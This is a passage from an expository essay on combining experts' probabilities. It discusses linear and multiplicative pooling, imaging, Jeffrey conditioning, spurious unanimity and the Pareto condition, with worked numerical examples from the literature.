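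Yang describes another kind of missing information. Suppose two forecasters both give a wet year this year a probability of 1/2. The first thinks next year will probably be like this year, and the second thinks it will probably be the opposite. After a wet year, the first gives another wet year a probability of 0.8, and the second gives it 0.2. A group that heard only these two numbers wouldn't know why the forecasters disagreed, and if it disliked that uncertainty, it might be more cautious than a group that had heard their full opinions. Both forecasters had given this year's rain the same probability, so the reweighting formula doesn't change their weights, and a linear pool with equal weights gives 1/2 for either group. A group that wants to be more cautious when it has heard only the numbers has to give up P2.

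### Updating without conditioning

Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, keeps linear pooling and fixed weights but changes how people learn. Under his alternative, *general imaging*, learning E moves set fractions of each state's probability to other states. These fractions depend on the states and on E, but not on anyone's probabilities.

Suppose that, on learning of an outbreak, everyone moves half the probability of "none" to "mild" and half to "severe". Alice's probabilities become (0, 0.55, 0.45) and Bob's stay at (0, 0, 1), so the equal-weight pool gives "mild" 0.275. If the department pools first, it has 0.05 on "mild" and adds half of the 0.45 on "none", which also gives 0.275. The order doesn't matter because moving fixed fractions of an average gives the same result as moving those fractions for each person and then averaging. Conditioning lacks this property because each person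 divides by their own probability of an outbreak. Leitgeb cites a theorem by Peter Gärdenfors that general imaging is the only kind of updating that always preserves averages.

Leitgeb's states describe only how the world is at present, however, and imaging suits news that the world has *changed*. If an infected traveller lands after the forecasts and starts an outbreak, Alice may have been right that there wasn't one before, so the forecast is no reason for the department to trust Alice less. If laboratory tests instead reveal an outbreak that was already under way, the forecast was a poor guide to the facts, and conditioning is appropriate. A group that used imaging in this second case could suffer the same kind of sure loss as before, since it would value a bet on "mild" at 0.275 after selling one at 1/11.

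Savage's states are complete descriptions, so they could include whether the traveller arrives. Experts who had probabilities for that event could condition on it too, so they wouldn't need imaging. Imaging is more useful when nobody had thought about the change in advance.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest that the group adopt a set of probability measures containing every weighted average of its experts' opinions. Conditioning any of these averages on an event gives an average of the experts' new opinions with different weights, and every possible weighting arises in this way. The set is therefore the same whether the group pools or conditions first. But a set doesn't determine what the group should do, and a group that uses the lowest-value rule can still reverse its choices after learning the event, as the urn group did.

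### Uncertain evidence

Often a group doesn't learn for certain that an event has occurred. Suppose an unreliable test comes back positive, and everyone agrees that this result is three times as likely if there is an outbreak as if there isn't. Alice and Bob should each multiply their probabilities for "mild" and "severe" by three and then rescale. Alice's probabilities become (0.75, 0.25, 0), and Bob's don't change.

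With a small change, the reweighting formula multiplies an expert's weight by how strongly the expert expected the evidence, instead of by the probability of the event. Alice scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and Bob scores 3, so their weights become 2/7 and 5/7. The new pool gives "mild" a probability of 2/7 × 0.25 = 1/14, the same as the department gets by updating its original pool directly.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a case where the uncertain evidence is another person's opinion. You think a candidate has a 40% chance of winning an election, and then you read an equally well-informed columnist who says 80%. You combine the two numbers somehow, then adjust your other opinions by *Jeffrey conditioning*, which leaves your probabilities given a win and your probabilities given a loss unchanged. Later you read a second columnist on another candidate and do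 the same. It seems that the order in which you read the columns shouldn't matter.

The order in which you read the columnists matters if you move halfway to each one's probability. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, you begin with a probability of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does and 0.4 that neither does. The second columnist gives the second candidate a probability of 0.6. Your final probability that the second candidate will win is about 0.59 if you read about the first candidate first, and about 0.63 if you read about the second first.

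Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among methods that treat the two people symmetrically and meet a few other mild conditions, only *multiplicative pooling* always avoids this. It multiplies your odds by the columnist's. Your odds for the first candidate are 2 to 3 and the columnist's are 4 to 1, so the result is 8 to 3, or a probability of about 73%. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so after both columns your probability for the second candidate is 21/29, or about 72%, in either order.

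This doesn't show that the health department should stop averaging. Pettigrew and Weisberg's result is about the order in which one person hears different sources, while Commutativity is about whether a group pools before or after learning something. The department can wait until it has heard all its experts and then pool once. Multiplicative pooling also treats each person's opinion as further evidence for the other, so two people who both say 70% end up at about 84%. A group that pooled this way would violate the Pareto condition, because it would pay 0.8 for a bet that both its members value at 0.7. Pettigrew and Weisberg say that no method is best for every purpose.

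### Can the weights change too fast?

The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that the reweighting formula can be far too drastic. In a version that Pettigrew discusses, two polling experts, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout long careers, so they have equal weights. Ann then gives some event X a probability of 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and X occurs. Ann's weight becomes 0.8 and Nate's 0.2, so this one prediction counts for more than their long records of equal accuracy. If Ann then gives a second event Y a probability of 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, the group's probability for Y is 0.74.

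Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but replies that the change is easy to undo. The weights would be equal again if the next event learned were one to which Nate gave probability 0.8 and Ann gave 0.2. He also replies that similar jumps occur in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and you have seen 500 heads and 500 tails. You consider the two biases equally likely, but if the next toss lands heads, your probability for the 80% bias rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

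The coin is not a very good comparison, because its bias is the same on every toss, so exactly one of the two hypotheses is right about all of them. Nobody thinks that either Nate or Ann has the true probabilities for every question, and their equal records suggest that each is sometimes the better guide. A full Bayesian treatment would allow for this, but O'Connor and colleagues point out that it requires probabilities for what each expert would say in each possible situation, which makes it impractical.

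The problem, however, comes from the correlations that linear pooling creates between events the experts consider independent, not from the updating rule. For two such events, X and Y, Nate gives "both" a probability of 0.02 and Ann gives it 0.72. The equal-weight pool assigns 0.37 to "both" and 0.5 to X, so the probability of Y given X is 0.37/0.5 = 0.74 before anyone has learned anything. Someone who finds 0.74 absurd should object to the pool, and therefore to one of the conditions that lead to it.

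The group could instead treat X and Y as independent and give each a probability of 0.5. Its probability for Y would then stay at 0.5 if X occurred. But this would violate the Pareto condition. A bet that pays 1 if both events occur or neither does is worth 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74 to both Nate and Ann, but only 0.5 to the group, which would turn it down at a price of 0.6. It is not clear that this is a mistake, because Nate expects to win the bet when neither event occurs, and Ann expects to win it when both do.

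## When experts agree for different reasons

Nate and Ann put the same value on their bet, but they expect to win it in different ways. Some economists and philosophers think a group may overrule this kind of agreement. If they are right, the argument for linear pooling fails, but not because of P2. A group can overrule its experts and still maximize expected utility with a single probability measure, so it can satisfy P2 while violating the Pareto condition, Monotonicity or both.

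### Two specialists and an interest rate

Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, imagines a central bank committee with two members, Laura and Ray, who are considering a rise in interest rates. Their decision depends on whether the rise would do only limited damage to both the labour market and the real estate sector. Laura specializes in the labour market and Ray in real estate, though each knows something about the other's field. Both think the effects on the two sectors are independent.

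| Probability of limited damage | Laura | Ray | Linear pool, equal weights | Laura on labour, Ray on real estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Suppose the rise is worth 100 if the damage is limited in both sectors and −50 otherwise, while leaving rates alone is worth 0. Laura and Ray both put the probability of limited damage in both sectors at 0.09, so they both value the rise at −36.5. The Pareto condition therefore requires the committee to rank the rise no higher than leaving rates alone. Every linear pool gives the same result, since it averages two equal probabilities. But if the committee trusts each member in their own field and treats the sectors as independent, the rise is worth 71.5.

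Hill calls the agreement on 0.09 spurious. Laura's figure is low because she is pessimistic about real estate, Ray's because he is pessimistic about the labour market, and each rejects the other's reason.

A committee that uses the last column of the table has an ordinary probability measure, so it can satisfy P2. It violates the Pareto condition by raising rates. It also violates Monotonicity. If both members had given each sector a probability of 0.3, they would still have given "both" 0.09 and valued the rise at −36.5, but the committee would have agreed with them.

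The linear pool also creates a correlation that neither member believes in, as it did for Nate and Ann. With equal weights, if the committee learns that the damage to the labour market is limited, its probability of limited damage to real estate falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Laura gave limited labour-market damage a higher probability than Ray did, so her weight rises to 0.9 on every subject, including the one that Ray knows better. The correlation disappears only if one member has all the weight, because the product of the pooled probabilities for the two sectors exceeds the pooled joint probability, 0.09, by 0.64w(1 − w), where w is Laura's weight.

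### Why one weight per expert is too few

A linear pool must put all its weight on Laura to give labour a probability of 0.9, and all its weight on Ray to give real estate 0.9. It can't do both, because an expert's weight is the same for every event.

Using different weights for different events can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose each member gets a weight of 3/4 in their own field and 1/4 in the other's. The committee then gives limited damage in each sector a probability of 0.7. It gives limited damage in both sectors 0.09, whatever weights it uses for that event, because each member does. The probability of limited damage in at least one sector is therefore 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.09 = 1.31, which is more than 1. The same problem arises whenever each specialist's weight in their own field is above about 0.56. To give its specialists more weight than that, the committee must give limited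 damage in both sectors a higher probability than either member does.

Hill avoids the contradiction by asking experts how confident they are in their probabilities. For each expert, every probability measure has a degree of implausibility. This degree is zero for the expert's best guess and rises as a measure moves away from that guess, faster on subjects where the expert is more confident. Under one version of the rule, the group averages these degrees across experts and adopts the measure with the lowest average.

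Ignoring a very small term for "both", Laura's degree of implausibility for a measure p might be

3/4 × (p(labour) − 0.9)² + 1/4 × (p(real estate) − 0.1)².

Ray's would swap the two weights and swap the two best guesses. The average is then lowest at 0.7 for each sector. The small term pulls the probability of "both" toward 0.09, but the other two numbers keep it from going below 0.4. If the members' best guess is that the sectors are independent, and the rule uses this instead of their figure for "both", the result is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the members were much more confident in their figure for "both" than in their figure for either sector, the rule would keep 0.09 and give each sector about 0.55.

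Linear pooling is a special case of this method. It results when implausibility depends only on the squared distance from an expert's best guess over all the states, with no extra weight for any subject. So in Hill's framework, a group that pools linearly treats its experts as though their confidence didn't vary by subject. Measuring distance by relative entropy instead produces geometric pooling.

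Hill also replaces the Pareto condition with a requirement about compromise. Each expert sets aside the opinions they hold least confidently until everyone's remaining opinions are consistent, and the group respects those remaining opinions. Laura could keep her 0.9 for labour and give up her 0.1 for real estate, while Ray kept 0.9 for real estate and gave up 0.1 for labour. Their remaining opinions imply a probability of at least 0.8 for "both", so the consensus would exclude 0.09.

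The method needs more information than linear pooling, and that information has to be reliable. Hill cites psychological research in which confidence tends to correlate with accuracy in many domains. In a simple model based on that research, his method gives more accurate probabilities on average than linear pooling. But an expert who knows that confidence brings influence has a reason to exaggerate it. The group also has to compare Laura's confidence with Ray's on a single scale.

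Dietrich and List (2013) propose a different remedy, in which the group first pools opinions about basic events and then uses the results to constrain its probabilities for other events. If the two sectors are basic and "both" is not, the committee can ignore the spurious agreement on 0.09. But Dietrich and List also show that, under several sets of assumptions, the group must pool opinions on the basic events linearly, or at least use the same formula for each of them, so the committee still could not trust Laura more about labour and Ray more about real estate.

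### When agreement points the other way

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) introduces the term "spurious unanimity" for a preference that people share for conflicting reasons. In his main example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to change very little. Mongin argues that an outsider deciding for them can rely only on their reasons, and that because those reasons conflict, the shared preference carries no weight.

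The people in this example differ in their tastes as well as their beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura consider a unanimity condition that applies only where tastes agree, so it wouldn't apply to the bridge. It would still apply to the interest-rate rise, because Laura and Ray want the same things.

Mongin has another example that involves no differences in taste. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that together they drew an even number of white balls (zero or two).

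Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who has drawn a white ball knows that the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and says 0.1. Someone who has drawn a black ball says 0.9. The observer can therefore work out what each person drew:

| Balls drawn | First report | Second report | Observer's probability of an even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
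| Black, white | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Black, black | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If both people say 0.1, every linear pool gives 0.1, but the observer knows that the number is even. Both people would prefer a sure payment of 0.5 to a bet that pays 1 if the number is even, while the observer should prefer the bet. This violates the Pareto condition. The first two rows also violate Monotonicity, because the first report rises, the second stays the same, and the observer's probability falls from 1 to 0. The observer still satisfies P2, because the observer reaches all these conclusions by conditioning a single probability measure.

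The example depends on the two people not hearing each other's reports. If they did, each would realize that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would change their answer to 1. The observer could then accept what they agreed on. Mongin suspects that for any fixed number of exchanges of reports, someone could construct a case that needs more.

*Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2014) therefore applies the Pareto condition only when the agreement is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The paper shows that even this restricted condition, together with a monotonicity condition, implies that the members have a common prior, meaning that they could have reached their opinions by starting from the same probabilities and then learning different things. The two conditions allow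 for private information, but they rule out experts who would disagree even if they had all the same information.

Yang replies that Mongin's example is about people who start with the same probabilities and receive private signals, whereas his own theorems are about experts who start with different probabilities and receive public information. This describes the two settings fairly, but an aggregation rule uses only the experts' probabilities, which don't show whether a disagreement comes from private information. A committee has to find out whether it does before relying on the unanimity conditions.

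### When disagreement casts doubt on an agreed value

Yang gives his own example against both unanimity conditions. A buyer is considering an antique that might be good in either of two ways, or bad. Suppose it is either a genuine piece from one of two workshops or a fake. Buying it is worth 100 if it is genuine and −200 if it is a fake, and not buying is worth 0.

Suppose all the experts are certain that it came from the first workshop. The buyer trusts them and buys. Now suppose instead that some are certain it came from the first workshop and the others are certain it came from the second. Every expert still values the purchase at 100. But some of them must be certain of something false, so the buyer may wonder whether any of them can recognize a fake. If the buyer's probability that it is a fake rises above 1/3, the purchase has a negative expected value.

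A buyer who refuses in the second case violates the Pareto condition, because every expert recommends buying. The buyer also violates Monotonicity, because no expert's valuation differs between the two cases. Refusing again doesn't violate P2, since the buyer can use an ordinary probability measure in each case. A linear pool can't represent the buyer's doubt, because if every expert gives "fake" a probability of zero, so does any average.

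An expert's other opinions can also cast doubt on a single opinion. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man phones two political science professors he doesn't know to ask whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. Their answers also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, which one professor rules out and the other evidently doesn't. The man should then ignore the second professor about Nixon's residence too. With fixed weights he can't, because a linear pool gives the same probability for New Jersey whether or not he has heard their other answers. Monotonicity prevents him from using what he has learned, as it prevented the clinic from adjusting its trust in the specialist.

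Yang accepts that a group may violate both conditions if it doubts its experts as a whole. He finds the conditions more plausible when the experts know the subject well or represent the range of opinion in the population. In either case, the group has less reason to be more pessimistic than all of them. Whether the group should accept the conditions therefore depends on what it believes about its experts, and the best argument for the Pareto condition makes the required beliefs explicit.

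### If exactly one expert is right

Suppose a group is sure that exactly one of its experts has the right probabilities, but doesn't know which. It can describe the states so that each one also specifies which expert is right. If the group learned that expert 1 was right, it would adopt expert 1's probabilities, and likewise for the others.

Suppose every expert finds f at least as good as g. Then f is at least as good as g given that expert 1 is right, given that expert 2 is right, and so on. These events cover all the possibilities, so by the sure-thing principle, f is at least as good as g overall. The businessman reasoned the same way about the election. So for a group with these beliefs, Savage's principle supports the Pareto condition as well as P2, even if the experts agree for different reasons.

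As Crès and colleagues noted, such a group should pool linearly, weighting each expert by the probability that this expert is right. For the weights to be the same for every profile, as Monotonicity requires, the group must also think that the experts' reports have no bearing on who is right. The man with the two professors thinks the reports do have a bearing on that.

This defence also shows what is wrong in the central bank example. If Laura might be right about one sector and Ray about the other, there are four possibilities:

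| Who is right about labour | Who is right about real estate | Probability of limited damage to both |
|---|---|---|
| Laura | Laura | 0.09 |
| Ray | Ray | 0.09 |
| Laura | Ray | 0.81 |
| Ray | Laura | 0.01 |

The sure-thing principle applies to all four rows, but Laura and Ray's agreement covers only the first two. If the committee considers the last two rows impossible, it should accept 0.09. If it considers all four equally likely, the average is 0.25, the same as if it gave each sector 0.5 and treated the sectors as independent. If it thinks each member has a 3/4 chance of being right in their own field, independently of the other, the average is 0.49, the same as under Hill's rule with independence. The committee satisfies P2 in every case, and it can reject its members' agreement because that agreement doesn't hold in every row.

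Yang's buyer is in a similar position. The defence assumes that someone on the panel is right, but the buyer suspects that nobody is. Adding a fifth row for "neither is right" would give the central bank the same freedom.

### If each expert has part of the evidence

The defence also fails when several experts are right at once. Both people who drew white balls from Mongin's urn were right to say 0.1, given what they had seen. But the observer would be wrong to adopt 0.1, because the observer has both reports and so knows more than either person did.

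Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show how much the correct answer can depend on where the experts' numbers come from. In one of their examples, two sources give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to a claim about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a probability of 0.3 if it is about one city and 0.8 if it is about the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the right answer is the average, 0.55. Exactly one of the two numbers applies, as the defence of the Pareto condition requires, and the weights in the average are the probabilities of the two readings.

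In another example, one source has examined an image and the other the accompanying text. Both started from a probability of 1/2, and their observations are independent given whether the claim is true. Here each report is evidence about the same question, so the right method is to multiply the odds. Multiplying 3 to 7 by 4 to 1 gives 12 to 7, or a probability of about 0.63. In simulations of the two situations, how often the claim was true matched the average in the first and the multiplied odds in the second.

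The starting probability matters too. If both sources had started from 0.3, the first source's report would add no information, and the combined probability would be 0.8, the second source's figure. So the same two reports can justify a combined probability of 0.55, 0.63 or 0.8.

Averaging and multiplying both give a probability above 1/2 exactly when the two reports add up to more than 1, so a group that bets only at even odds would make the same bets with either method. At a price of 0.6, however, only the group that multiplies would buy a bet on the claim.

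Pettigrew and Weisberg's multiplicative pooling uses the same calculation, and it violates the Pareto condition when the sources agree. The group is right to violate this condition if the sources' evidence is independent. Tammet and colleagues calculate that the group should then assign a probability of 0.94 when two sources each report 0.8. The group can still satisfy P2 because it is conditioning on all the evidence.

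Overlapping evidence can call for the opposite correction. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) describes two people who estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from the tosses they have seen. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both say 0.3, but that number alone doesn't show how many tosses each person saw or whether they saw some of the same ones.

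Suppose that each had seen only ten tosses, with three heads, and that they had no tosses in common. They then watch ten more tosses together, all of which land heads. Each has now seen 13 heads in 20 tosses and says 0.65. Between them, however, they have seen 16 heads in 30 tosses, which suggests about 0.53. Every linear pool gives 0.65, because it counts the ten shared tosses once for each person. Multiplying the odds would be worse, giving about 0.78. Babic and colleagues recommend combining the evidence itself and counting each piece once. They accept that a group may not know what its experts' opinions rest on. In such cases they use their method as a standard for judging whether a combined probability is reasonable.

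The philosopher Richard Bradley proved a more general result in 2018. As Romeijn describes it, if a group shares a common prior with its experts, defers to them because they have more evidence, and pools linearly, then the experts' opinions must always be equal. To see why, suppose the group gives two experts positive weights w and 1 − w.

1. If the group hears only that the first expert's probability is x, it should adopt x, because the first expert knows everything the group knows and more.
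2. Before it hears the second report, the group's probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with. So x = wx + (1 − w)y, where y is the second report it expects on average. This means that y = x.
3. The same holds with the experts' roles reversed. So whichever report the group hears first, it must expect the other to match it on average.
4. Call the reports R₁ and R₂. By step 3, the average value of R₁R₂ equals the average values of both R₁² and R₂². The average of (R₁ − R₂)² is therefore zero, so the reports can never differ.

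Averaging can fail when experts agree for different reasons. Suppose two experts are each equally likely to report a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 for an event, whatever the other reports. The event's probability is 0.7 if both say 0.6, 0.5 if they differ, and 0.3 if both say 0.4. After hearing one report of 0.6, the group should assign a probability of 0.6, because the second report is equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.5. If the second report is also 0.6, the group should move to 0.7, but any average of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6. Adding the two reports and subtracting the starting probability of 0.5 gives the correct result here. This formula violates the Pareto condition, but a group that uses it is conditioning correctly and can satisfy P2.

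Romeijn notes that Philip Dawid and Julia Mortera later refined and corrected Bradley's result. He also points out that one can always construct a Bayesian model in which linear pooling is the right response to other people's opinions, as long as the model doesn't have to include a common prior and deference. In the simplest case, with one other person, you must expect that person's probability to equal yours on average. Romeijn suggests that assuming a common prior and deference may be too strict, or even unrealistic, for real people. So Bradley's result counts against averaging the opinions of experts who differ only in their evidence, but it doesn't apply to experts who judge the same evidence differently.

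A committee can often find out whether its experts disagree because they have different evidence or because they judge the same evidence differently by letting them talk before it pools their opinions. If Laura hears Ray's evidence about real estate and moves to 0.9, and Ray does the same about labour, each will assign "both" a probability of 0.81, and every linear pool will give the same figure. If Laura hears everything Ray knows about real estate and still says 0.1, they differ in judgement. The committee must then decide whether Ray is the better judge of real estate. If it thinks each expert is the better judge in their own field, it still has a reason to reject the 0.09 on which they agree.
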